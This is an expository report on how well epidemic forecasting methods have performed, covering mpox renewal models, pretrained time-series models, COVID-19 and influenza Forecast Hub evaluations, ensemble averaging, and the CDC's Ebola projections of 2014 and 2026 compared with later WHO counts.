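A forecaster can also add knowledge about how a disease spreads. Green and colleagues tried this for mpox, which spread in Europe and North America in 2022 almost entirely among men who have sex with men. They wanted to model the early infection of highly connected people without measuring the contact network.

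They started from a renewal model, in which today's infections depend on earlier ones:

I(t) = R(t) × S(t) × [w_1·I(t−1) + w_2·I(t−2) + …].

Here S(t) is the share of the population not yet infected, and w_s is the share of transmission that happens s days after infection. With S(t) alone, the model treats everyone as equally connected. Green and colleagues therefore let R itself fall along a reversed S-shaped curve:

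R(t) = R_end + (R_start − R_end) / (1 + e^(−δ(T−t))).

R stays close to R_start at first, falls fastest around day T and then levels off at R_end. The parameter δ sets the speed of the fall. The idea is that a few people with very many one-time partners drive the early spread, and that longer partnerships sustain a lower rate of transmission after most of those people have been infected.

Green and colleagues compared this model with four others on simulated epidemics and on the first wave of mpox in five cities. The first used only the counts and treated their logarithm as a random walk, so that each value equals the last plus noise. The second was a renewal model in which R followed a random walk. The third let R drift downward, and the fourth made R fall as the share of people infected grew. Each model forecast weekly cases four weeks ahead. The table shows the average error, measured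 by the continuous ranked probability score. This score is in units of cases and, like the WIS, evaluates the whole forecast distribution. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Barcelona | London | Madrid | New York | San Francisco | Simulated, equal contacts | Simulated, unequal contacts | Simulated, realistic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
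| Random walk in cases | 119 | 66 | 88 | 303 | 42 | 429 | 116 | 294 |
| Random walk in R | 970 | 381 | 474 | 1,220 | 248 | 86 | 370 | 910 |
| R drifts downward | 158 | 48 | 57 | 295 | 20 | 249 | 123 | 352 |
| R falls with share infected | 137 | 439 | 265 | 970 | 277 | 459 | 87 | 156 |
| R falls along an S-curve | 83 | 28 | 56 | 180 | 17 | 400 | 62 | 125 |

The S-curve model had the lowest error in every city, although its lead in Madrid was tiny, and the model with a downward drift did better there on a logarithmic scale. The S-curve model had 30 to 60 percent less error than the random walk in cases, which is a large gain for a forecast four weeks ahead.

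Adding theory helped only when the theory suited the outbreak. In the five cities, the renewal model with a random walk in R had four to eight times the error of the random walk in cases, because it kept predicting growth as the epidemics slowed. It was the best model by far when everyone in the simulation had the same number of contacts, where the S-curve model had nearly five times its error. A forecaster has to know which kind of network the disease is spreading through, which early case counts don't show.

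The model's success in the cities doesn't prove that infections among highly connected people caused the slowdown. Green and colleagues say that changes in behaviour and vaccination could equally explain it, since both would lower R. The model allows R only to fall, so its forecasts would be wrong if R rose again, for example because people relaxed their precautions. That assumption was safer in 2026 than it would have been in June 2022, because by 2026 researchers knew that the first waves had risen once and declined. The researchers also assumed no reporting delays. In a live forecast, late reports could easily look like the start of the slowdown that the model predicts.

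### Learning from other series

Forecasters can also supplement a short case series by using a pretrained model, which has learned from millions of other series. These models, such as Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, are often called foundation models.

Chronos-2 cuts a series into blocks of 16 values, compares them with one another and predicts 21 points of the probability distribution for each future date. The real series that Ansari and colleagues list in its training data cover subjects such as electricity use, taxi trips, weather and web traffic, and none of the datasets is devoted to disease. They also trained the model on artificial series with many kinds of trends and cycles. Anything it has learned about epidemics must therefore come mostly from general patterns, such as how often a rise continues or reverses.

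*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Chronos-2 and TimesFM with 12 models trained on each dataset and with a naive forecast, which repeats the last value. It used 40 datasets, including 21 on COVID-19 and nine on dengue. The forecast horizons ranged from 7 to 30 days for daily data, 4 to 12 weeks for weekly data and 6 to 24 months for monthly data.

The two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, performed best at all horizons. Chronos-2 had the best average rank at the two shorter horizons and TimesFM at the longest (2.21 out of 15), but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The naive forecast had the highest median error throughout. At short horizons, some of the simpler trained models were competitive, including random forests, which average many decision trees. Trained models also did better on mosquito-borne diseases, whose outbreaks tend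 to be sudden. On short series with many zeros, the pretrained models had no consistent advantage.

The pretrained models' lead may be smaller in practice than in this test. Panja and colleagues left most settings of the trained models at their defaults, and acknowledge that tuning could improve those models. The naive forecast was also at a disadvantage on the 19 datasets with daily counts. If few cases are recorded on Sundays and the series ends on a Sunday, the naive forecast stays low all week. Repeating the previous week's pattern would have been a fairer comparison. The benchmark also scores only single numbers, not intervals. Panja and colleagues don't mention using the counts as they stood on each forecast date, so the ranking may not hold for live forecasts from unrevised counts.

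Ansari and colleagues did use vintages, the data as published at the time, when they tested Chronos-2 on respiratory illness. They forecast weekly rates of acute respiratory infection and influenza-like illness in 31 European countries for 67 dates between October 2024 and January 2026, and compared the results with the ensemble of RespiCast, the European Forecast Hub for respiratory diseases. With only one country's past rates as input, Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. Forecasting all the countries together improved the forecasts further, since a wave in one country can give some warning of a wave in another.

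This is good evidence that a model can get more out of a case series than simple curve fitting does, at least for seasonal diseases with a long record. But it covers only one full winter and part of another, and it compares median scores, which a few very bad forecasts would hardly affect. *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation* (Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues) likewise found strong short-term accuracy in tests of five pretrained models on diseases including influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue.

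Pretraining doesn't supply the causes missing from the case counts. A model that receives only the counts will give two cities with the same past counts the same forecast, even if cases are rising in one because of a new variant and in the other because of more testing. At best, its intervals will reflect how often similar curves kept rising in its training data. Chronos-2 also forecasts each date separately rather than producing whole possible epidemic curves, so its output doesn't directly give the probability that the peak will fall in a particular week.

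A model that uses only past case counts can also do little at the very start of an outbreak. Ansari and colleagues say that Chronos-2 becomes less accurate when a series has fewer than about ten observations, which is roughly the first two months of weekly counts. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system that can choose from more than 30 forecasting models, including persistence, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. When the case history is too short to test these models, the system makes no numerical forecast and instead has a language model assess the risk from official reports.

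## How forecasts of cases and admissions have performed

The best records of how well epidemic forecasts work come from Forecast Hubs. In the largest test of case forecasts, Lopez and colleagues scored 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made for the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub between July 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead. About 97 percent were for single counties, and the rest were for states, territories and the whole country.

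### COVID-19 cases in the United States

In Lopez and colleagues' study, only 7 of 22 models beat the persistence baseline for the states, 11 beat it for the country as a whole, and six did both. Two models, the Hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. These results are less favourable than the abstract, where Lopez and colleagues write that most case forecasts beat the baseline.

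Most of the models' prediction intervals were also too narrow. One model's 95 percent intervals contained only 23 percent of the later counts, and no model's 50 percent intervals contained more than 36 percent. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95 percent intervals contained at least 90 percent of the counts at each of the county, state and national levels. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so it was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

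Forecasts made four weeks ahead had larger errors and lower coverage than those made one week ahead. National cases fell much faster in January 2021 than the ensemble had predicted, and rose much faster in December 2021. In both months, only the one-week intervals contained the reported number. But in November 2020, as the winter wave began, even the ensemble's one-week intervals contained the count in fewer than half of the states and territories.

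Most models had a larger advantage over the baseline for the country than for single states, and for large counties than for small ones. A likely reason is that random variation is proportionally larger when counts are small. In a county with 10 expected cases in a week, random variation alone has a standard deviation of about 3 cases, or 32 percent of the expected count, compared with 1 percent in a state with 10,000 expected cases. A model can therefore estimate the growth rate correctly in the small county and still do no better than the baseline. The ensemble was an exception, as its relative WIS was about the same at every scale.

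### Growth, peaks and decline

The forecasts were worst when cases were changing fast. Coverage of the 95 percent intervals fell below 50 percent during growth in three waves (winter 2020, Delta and Omicron). Teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline. The ensemble often gave the right direction, but cases rose or fell faster than it predicted.

Lopez and colleagues also checked when forecasters were confident of growth, meaning the whole 50 percent interval was above the latest count. Such forecasts were most common for weeks at the peak, when growth was ending.

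During growth, the baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most of the models only because its intervals were wider. Suppose an area has 1,000 cases this week and 1,500 next week. The baseline predicts 1,000, with a 95 percent interval from 400 to 1,600. A model predicts 1,150, with an interval from 1,050 to 1,250. The model's central estimate is closer, but its interval score (lower is better) is 200 + 40 × 250 = 10,200, while the baseline's is 1,200.

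The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, early in the Omicron wave, because coverage had been low in one surge after another. The last forecasts it posted were the ensemble's worst. In most places, the later counts were outside the 95 percent interval at every horizon.

Revisions to the counts explain little of this. When Lopez and colleagues excluded every week whose count was later revised, the comparison between models and phases stayed essentially the same.

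The failure extended to models that used more than a single data series. Of the 26 models in the study, 12 used demographic data, seven used hospital data and seven used data on people's movements. Only three assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Many teams described their methods too briefly for anyone to tell from the scores whether the extra data helped.

### Simple extrapolation over a week or two

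*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared simple methods with elaborate ones in real time. The researchers published their evaluation plan in advance and collected forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks, starting on 12 October 2020. They added three simple methods of their own: a persistence baseline, an extrapolation of the change between the last two weekly counts, and exponential smoothing. The table gives each method's WIS relative to the persistence baseline (below 1 is better).

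| | German cases, 1 week | German cases, 2 weeks | Polish cases, 1 week | Polish cases, 2 weeks | German deaths, 1 week | German deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from two weeks | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Median ensemble of all models | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

One week ahead, both simple methods clearly beat the baseline for cases, and the ensemble did better still. Two weeks ahead, the simple methods had almost no advantage over the baseline for cases, and the same was true of the ensemble in Germany. The forecasts of 19 October show why, with predictions for the next four weeks ranging from a return to the lower counts of earlier weeks to exponential growth. Several models had correctly identified the rise, but the curve then flattened, probably because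 of a partial lockdown and new testing rules.

Extrapolation did worse than the baseline for Polish deaths, with 4 percent more error one week ahead and 33 percent more two weeks ahead. Each figure comes from only nine or ten forecasts of a single wave, so small differences between methods mean little.

Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, compared a similar method with the American and European ensembles over a longer period, for deaths only. They call it the Euler forecast, after a standard way of solving differential equations in small steps. It extends the current rate of change in a straight line:

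forecast for week t + k = y_t + k × (w_t − w_(t−1)),

where y_t is the latest weekly count and w is a smoothed version of the series. If 1,200 people died this week and the smoothed series has just risen by 100, the forecast is 1,300 deaths for next week and 1,600 for the fourth week. The next table adds up the absolute errors of all the one-week forecasts.

| Weekly deaths, one week ahead | Euler forecast | Latest count repeated | Ensemble |
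|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2020 to June 2021 | 49,925 | 52,660 | 52,885 |
| United States, up to January 2022 | 93,645 | 94,108 | 84,870 |
| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022 | 28,769 | 30,353 | 30,942 |

The Euler forecast had the smallest total error in two of the three comparisons, although the American ensemble drew on the work of more than 65 research groups. But in Europe it was closer than the ensemble in only 36 percent of weeks, so its lower total error must have come from a few weeks in which the ensemble missed badly. The Euler forecast clearly did worse at four weeks ahead. The American ensemble's total error was about 35 percent smaller in the first comparison, and the Euler forecast was closer only 16 percent of the time in the second.

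The trend contributed little to these results, since repeating the latest count did nearly as well. In the second comparison, the trend reduced the total error by only half a percent. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher had smoothed the series so heavily there that it was almost flat, leaving little trend to extend. They used a different smoothing setting in each comparison, though they say the choice made little difference. They also don't mention using the death counts as first published, so the Euler forecast may have benefited from later corrections.

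A forecaster can forecast by hand, adding a small correction to the latest count. One week ahead, these forecasts were about as accurate as the ensembles' central estimates, but they lack the prediction interval that a hospital would also need.

### Exponential smoothing in early 2020

*Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) describes live forecasts made with exponential smoothing at the very start of the pandemic. The two researchers predicted the cumulative number of confirmed cases worldwide ten days ahead and posted each forecast on Twitter. They used a version of the method in which the trend multiplies the count by a constant factor each day. They sometimes kept this version even when one with a straight-line trend fitted better, because they considered it safer to predict too many cases than too few.

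The first forecast, made on 31 January from ten daily totals, predicted 209,000 cases by 10 February. The actual total was just under 43,000, an error of 388 percent. The next three forecasts were off by 7.7, 6.2 and 12.1 percent.

These later errors look small partly because the totals are cumulative. The fourth forecast, made on 1 March, predicted 112,000 cases by 11 March, and the total reached 127,000. About 88,000 of those cases were already known on 1 March, so the forecast missed about 15,000 of the roughly 39,000 new cases, or 40 percent. By the same calculation, the second forecast was off by about 18 percent of the new cases and the third by about 42 percent.

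All four totals fell inside the 90 percent intervals, but the intervals were too wide to be much use. The third forecast had a central estimate of 83,000 and an upper limit of about 600,000.

The worldwide total also combined two very different epidemics. By late February the outbreak in China was slowing while new ones grew in South Korea, Iran and Italy, and the total appeared to be levelling off. Petropoulos and Makridakis write that the slowdown suggested COVID-19 would cause no serious problems, particularly outside mainland China. In March they forecast China and the rest of the world separately. The central estimate hardly changed, at 207,000 instead of 210,000, but the interval became much narrower.

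### Why death forecasts did better

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States were generally better than forecasts of cases. Lopez and colleagues note that most teams' death forecasts beat the baseline, and that the ensemble had lower relative WIS and higher coverage for deaths than for cases. In Germany and Poland, Bracher and colleagues found that several models beat the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but they did so for cases only at shorter horizons.

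Deaths have probably been easier to forecast than cases because forecasters can use earlier case counts to predict them. If 1 percent of people with a confirmed infection die, typically three weeks after their positive test, and 20,000 people test positive this week, a forecaster can expect about 200 deaths three weeks from now. Most of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already in the case counts, whereas many of those who will test positive in two weeks have not yet caught the virus. Forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which also used local case counts, did well too.

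Case forecasters have no equally good early indicator. McDonald and colleagues tested insurance claims, survey answers and searches, which improved case forecasts only modestly.

Earlier cases can't be the whole explanation, because the extrapolation from two weekly counts used no case data and still matched the ensemble for German deaths one week ahead. Some patients die within days of a positive test and others after many weeks, which smooths the death curve and makes it easier to extend. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble's error was 12 percent lower than the extrapolation's. This may be because case counts become more useful further ahead, but nine forecasts are too few to be sure.

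Deaths are easier to forecast partly because they lag infections, but this lag also makes the forecasts less useful. By the time deaths begin to rise, infections have been rising for weeks, and officials have lost time they could have used to act.

### Influenza and other winter infections since 2024

Recent seasonal forecasts have a better record than the COVID-19 case forecasts. For the 2025/26 influenza season, CDC scored 39 models on their forecasts of hospital admissions in every state, the District of Columbia and nationally. Twelve models, including the FluSight ensemble, beat the persistence baseline in every location. Google's model ranked first overall and the ensemble seventh, as Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*.

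Comparing forecasts of influenza admissions with forecasts of COVID-19 cases isn't quite fair. Influenza returns every winter, so models can learn from earlier seasons, and hospital admissions depend less than case counts on who gets tested. The influenza season was also moderate, and no new pandemic virus appeared.

Even so, the ensemble forecast fast changes poorly. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. The increase in late December and the decrease in mid-January both fell outside the ensemble's 50 and 95 percent intervals.

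German forecasters had similar trouble the winter before. Schienle describes a live project in which eight models predicted doctor's visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. The data were subject to revision, so the models first made a nowcast and then forecast from it. Most models beat simple benchmarks, and the intervals were well calibrated overall. But many of the predicted curves were too flat and turned too early. Those for severe infections, for example, turned down in late January, but the actual peak came in mid-February. Overall calibration can still look good after such a miss, because few weeks of a season are near the peak.

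The American influenza season of 2024/25 was unusual too. It had two peaks several weeks apart. Admissions were highest in early February, more than a month later than the season before, at over 50,000 a week, about twice the previous season's peak. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* tested a method that fits a fixed linear rule for predicting each stretch of the series from the one before. In the first five weeks of the season, it beat both the persistence baseline and one of FluSight's historically strongest models, nationally and for the states. This is encouraging for methods that learn from past values, but the baseline is easiest to beat when admissions are rising steadily, and results from five weeks early in one season are little evidence of how well the method forecasts peaks.

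### What an ensemble can and can't correct

Averaging several forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. If one model predicts 80 cases too many and another 60 too few, their average is only 10 too high. Suppose k models have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is c. The standard deviation of the average forecast's error is then

σ × √(c + (1 − c)/k).

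With c = 0.5, averaging two models reduces this error by 13 percent, averaging four reduces it by 21 percent, and averaging eight reduces it by 25 percent. The reduction cannot exceed 29 percent, however many models are averaged, because averaging does not reduce the part of the error that the models share.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found much the same pattern in real forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in five European countries from March 2021 to March 2022. For each country, they took the models with enough forecasts and scored the median forecast of every possible combination of two or more models.

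Most of the improvement from adding models came by the third or fourth model. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the persistence baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another in accuracy, so the choice of models mattered less. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because two large ensembles drawn from the same small pool must share many models. But small ensembles with no models in common also became more similar in accuracy as they grew.

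Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, likewise found that ensemble forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 in the United States need more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that adding more models after that brings smaller improvements.

Some small ensembles did better than the one with all the models, but Becker and colleagues found no consistent improvement from picking the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. For deaths, this more often made the forecasts worse. A model that does well while cases are falling may do badly when they start to rise. Giving more weight to models with better recent scores made little difference either, and the American Hub's weighted ensemble of case forecasts did not beat its simple median.

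Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing different types of models in an ensemble, although in theory this should make the models' errors less alike. They had few single-type ensembles, such as purely statistical ones, to compare with the mixed ones. They advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median of their forecasts. This advice assumes that no model is consistently terrible, since their data included no such model.

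An ensemble isn't always the most accurate forecast. The ensemble for American influenza came seventh in 2025/26, and the German ensemble of 2024/25 was among the best approaches but didn't consistently beat its members. But in the European project RespiCast, the ensemble beat individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds over two winters, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025). An ensemble is still useful because nobody knows before the season which models will beat it.

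Taking a median can also flatten a peak. In this example, three models agree on the height of the peak but disagree on its date.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Model B | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Model C | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Median | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Every model predicts a week with 1,000 cases, but the ensemble predicts 600 throughout. A single model can produce the same effect if it simulates many possible curves and reports the median for each week. This may partly explain why the German curves were too flat, though not why they turned too early.

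An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its models share. If every team works from the same case counts and none expects a new variant, all their forecasts will be too low when one arrives. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes an ensemble that averaged about three models. The first Omicron wave was the only time all four teams contributed, and it was also when the ensemble did worst. The fourth model probably did no harm, but it didn't make up for how hard the wave was to forecast. The American Hub's ensemble drew on far more teams, and its case forecasts were also worst in that wave.

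## The Ebola projections of 2014 and 2026

Forecast Hubs mostly stop at four weeks, but in two Ebola epidemics the CDC published figures for three to four months ahead.

### How the CDC reached 1.4 million

In September 2014, the CDC projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) explain the calculation in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They built a spreadsheet model in which people catch the virus, incubate it, become infectious, and recover or die. The model sorted patients into those in treatment units, those isolated well enough at home to infect few others, and those with no effective isolation. They adjusted the sizes of these groups until the model's curve matched the cases reported up to late August.

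The researchers then ran the model forward, assuming that nothing would change. It projected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September and 550,000 by 20 January. About 2.5 times as many treatment beds were in use in late August as the model implied, so the researchers multiplied the projected cases by 2.5 to correct for underreporting and got 1.4 million.

Growth from 8,000 to 550,000 cases in 112 days means cases double about every 18 days. If the doubling time had lengthened to 30 days at the end of September, the same calculation would have given about 106,000 reported cases instead of 550,000.

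The whole epidemic, which lasted until 2016 and also affected Guinea, ended with just over 28,000 reported cases. The projection of 1.4 million included unreported cases, so the fairer comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which was still about 20 times the reported total.

The CDC's defenders usually say that it published a scenario projection, not a forecast. The CDC calculated the 1.4 million by assuming no further intervention and no change in people's behaviour. In a second scenario, about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or effective isolation at home by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. The CDC meant the comparison to persuade governments to act quickly, and its director, Thomas Frieden, said at the time that he did not expect the worst case to happen.

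This defence is partly fair, because the assumed conditions did not hold and the final count therefore can't refute the projection. But the CDC gave no probability for the worst case, and people were always likely to change their behaviour once they saw neighbours dying. New cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn of 2014, before most of the planned treatment centres had opened. Readers also remembered the number better than its conditions. In 2026 Newsday called some of the CDC's modelling from that epidemic "way off".

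### Why Ebola predictions tend to be too high

*Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020) reviewed 35 predictions for Ebola and found that 25 of them (71 percent) were too high. If each prediction were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, a result this lopsided would happen only about one time in 100. But predictions for the same epidemic tend to err in the same direction, so this is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems.

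One explanation is that people changed their behaviour, for example by avoiding sick people and burying the dead more safely. Another is that transmission was clustered. Suppose each patient has ten close contacts and infects two of them. A model in which people mix at random gives each of the two ten new contacts. In a real family, the two share most of their contacts, some of whom are already ill or dead. The chain of infection can therefore end while almost everyone in the country is still susceptible.

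### The CDC's scenarios of June 2026

Mooring and colleagues simulated the Bundibugyo virus outbreak in the DRC with a branching process, which follows infections from person to person. Each simulated outbreak began with one person who caught the virus from an animal. That person infected a random number of others, and each of them did the same.

The researchers matched this model's simulations to assumed death totals instead of fitting the model to the case counts. On 24 May the official figures were 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so they tried 50, 100 and 200 as the true number. For each, they kept 500 simulations that reached the assumed number by 24 May and had a first death by 24 April. They based their assumptions about how fast the virus spreads mostly on earlier Ebola outbreaks. The reproduction numbers in the simulations they kept were nearly identical to the ones they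 had assumed, so the death counts provided almost no information about how fast this outbreak was growing.

From 24 May, a fixed share of patients in each simulation entered isolation, on average two days after their symptoms began, and then infected nobody else. The median reproduction number before isolation was 2.51. If a share s of patients never infected anyone, it would fall to

R = 2.51 × (1 − s),

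which is below 1 only if s is above 60 percent. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because patients can infect others before they enter isolation. The table gives this approximate R and the CDC's results for 22 August, assuming 50 deaths by 24 May.

| Share of patients isolated | Approximate R | Simulations with 20,000 or more cases | Simulations with 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
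| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

The results also depended on the outbreak's starting size. With 70 percent isolation, 6 percent of simulations reached 10,000 cases if 50 people had died by 24 May, and 42 percent did if 200 had.

News reports simplified these results. WFTV (2026) described scenarios "spanning from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000", but most simulations with 70 percent isolation stayed below 10,000. In ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026), Satish Pillai, who managed the CDC's Ebola response, said that actual isolation appeared to be at the lower end, which made 20,000 cases sound like the expected outcome. In NPR's *Ebola outbreak could rival the worst on record unless world acts* (2026), the epidemiologist Justin Lessler was less pessimistic and thought local efforts could make a difference, though he considered outbreaks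 of that size "completely possible".

### The verdict depends on the count

The simulations ended on 22 August. WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026) gives 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths for that day, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August. Compared with these figures, 20,000 looks far too high.

But the model simulated every case, including those that no laboratory confirms. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Yap Boum of Africa CDC as saying that only 30 to 40 percent of cases were being detected. In July, WHO warned that the outbreak could be at least two to four times the official size, which means detection could be even lower.

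| Share of cases confirmed | Implied number of cases on 22 August | The CDC's size category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,514 | Under 10,000 |
| 50% | 11,028 | 10,000 to 19,999 |
| 33% | About 16,500 | 10,000 to 19,999 |
| 25% | 22,056 | 20,000 or more |

The outbreak was smaller than 10,000 cases only if more than 55 percent of cases had been confirmed, and it had passed 20,000 if fewer than 28 percent had. Boum's range implies between 10,000 and 20,000 cases. If the true number was three times the official one, there were about 17,400 cases by 26 August, which is close to the warning of 20,000.

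With 70 percent isolation and 50 early deaths, 94 percent of simulations had fewer than 10,000 cases, and only 10 percent had 2,000 or more deaths. The confirmed deaths therefore look unusually high for that scenario, even though the number of confirmed cases looks ordinary.

The estimates of the true size are uncertain too. One method uses the number of infected travellers detected in another country. If ten are detected in Uganda and each infected person in the DRC had a 1 percent chance of being detected there, the outbreak has about 1,000 cases. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* describes two complications. About 65 percent of trips to Uganda from the affected area lasted less than a day, which leaves little time to detect an infection. If this halves the chance of detection, the estimate doubles to 2,000. But the patients found in Uganda had gone there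 to seek medical care. If illness makes people four times as likely to travel, the estimate falls to 500.

Deaths provide a rough check on the claim that the outbreak was three times its official size. In the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, about 30 and 50 percent of patients died. At 30 percent, 16,500 cases would lead to about 5,000 deaths, some 2,300 more than had been confirmed. Some of those patients might still have been alive on 22 August, and undetected cases may be milder. If these two factors don't explain the gap, health workers must have missed many deaths as well as many cases.

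Even an exact case count would not show whether the CDC's model was right, because nobody knows what share of patients entered isolation. About 16,500 cases would fit the 20 percent scenario reasonably well, because a fifth of its simulations ended between 10,000 and 19,999.

### Extending the confirmed totals

A plain extrapolation predicts the confirmed total, so it doesn't require an estimate of the outbreak's true size. This report's own extrapolation, below, uses confirmed cases in the DRC from successive WHO bulletins, beginning with *Weekly External Situation Report 02* (2026).

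| Date | Confirmed total | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | 33 | |
| 24 May | 105 | 12 |
| 27 May | 125 | 7 |
| 6 June | 515 | 39 |
| 10 June | 676 | 40 |
| 17 June | 896 | 31 |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 40 |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 47 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 99 |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 82 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 81 |

The simplest approach is to extend the change between the last two totals. As a straight line, the total h days after 26 August is

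5,794 + 80.6 × h.

As an exponential curve, it is

5,794 × e^(0.0155h),

which doubles about every 45 days. The next table compares both with the totals that WHO later published.

| Date | Days ahead | Straight line | Exponential | WHO's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | 12 | 6,762 | 6,977 | 6,757 |
| 23 September | 28 | 8,052 | 8,938 | 7,890 |
| 6 October | 41 | 9,100 | 10,930 | 8,728 |
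| 3 November | 69 | 11,358 | 16,861 | 10,668 |
| 17 November | 83 | 12,487 | 20,942 | 11,613 |
| 2 December | 98 | 13,697 | 26,416 | 12,550 |

Twelve days ahead, the straight line was off by five cases from WHO's total, and the exponential was 3 percent too high. By 17 November, when WHO reported 11,613 cases, the line was 8 percent too high and the exponential was 80 percent too high. By 2 December, the exponential was more than double WHO's total of 12,550.

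WHO reported 5,819 new cases between 26 August and 17 November. The straight-line projection of new cases for that period was 15 percent too high, and the exponential projection was 2.6 times the reported number.

A straight line through cumulative totals implies a constant number of new cases per day, which is the central estimate of a persistence baseline. The line did well because new cases had levelled off at about 80 a day in August and then fell only slowly. In early October WHO reported that weekly cases had gone from 475 to 487 over three weeks.

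The exponential was sometimes more accurate than the line. Extending the change between the totals for 1 July and 15 July (the latter from WHO) to 26 August would have given 4,116 cases with the line, 29 percent too few, and 6,540 with the exponential, 13 percent too many. Both forecasts would have been poor if made from the totals for 10 June (published by WHO) and 17 June, at about 3,100 cases for the line and 15,000 for the exponential. In late August, the flat daily counts were a good reason to prefer the line, but a forecaster could not tell from them how long the plateau would last.

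The choice of starting date matters even more for the exponential. An exponential curve through the first and last totals in the series, 33 and 5,794, gives about 423,000 cases by 17 November, 36 times the real total. A straight line through the same two totals gives 10,576, which is 9 percent too few. Its slope averages the slow start with the faster summer, and happens to be close to the autumn pace.

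### Testing and revisions

Some of the growth in the totals came from testing. RTÉ (2026) reports that the common Ebola tests used at first did not detect the Bundibugyo species. Testing capacity was also limited, and by 27 May laboratories had tested only 648 of the 774 samples collected, according to WHO. Confirmed cases quadrupled over the next ten days, which WHO said at the time was partly because laboratories had worked through the backlog. An exponential curve through the confirmed totals at the start and end of those ten days would have reached 49 million cases by 26 August.

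The number of laboratories rose from two at the start to 22 in August. By then they could test more than 3,000 samples a day but received only 400 to 500, so laboratory capacity was no longer the main limit on the national count. Finding patients and collecting their samples was harder. WHO attributed part of the rise in June to more surveillance and testing, but by August it thought most of the increase came from the spread of the outbreak.

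The largest revision to the confirmed total came on 22 July. TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) lists 2,536 confirmed cases for 21 July, and To Vima's *Congo Ebola Cases Surpass 3,000 After Data Review* (2026) gives 2,905 after the review. The total rose by 369, compared with about 69 a day before. WHO explained that the increase included cases from earlier in the outbreak. The revision partly accounts for the 99 new cases a day in the second half of July.

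A forecaster who didn't know this would have made a much worse forecast. An exponential curve through the totals for 15 and 30 July gives about 9,300 cases by 26 August. If roughly 300 of the added cases belonged before 15 July, moving them there lowers the forecast to about 7,400. That is still too high, but the correction removes more than half of the error.

Suspected cases would have been a worse series to extrapolate. They fell by 87 percent, from 906 on 27 May to 116 on 1 June (the lower figure is from TravelHealthPro). Officials had removed people who had since tested positive or negative, so the fall did not mean that the outbreak had shrunk.

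### Insecurity, deaths outside treatment centres and new zones

Attacks and displacement can raise the confirmed total by helping the virus spread, or lower it by keeping health workers from finding patients. WHO had recorded 12 attacks on health care by mid-August, and in December it reported that insecurity was still rising. Health workers were then following up 79 to 84 percent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent. New confirmed cases had fallen from about 81 a day in August to 62 a day in late November. Infections may have fallen by that much, or health workers may have found a smaller share of them. The straight line's success in predicting confirmed cases is therefore not good evidence that it also tracked infections.

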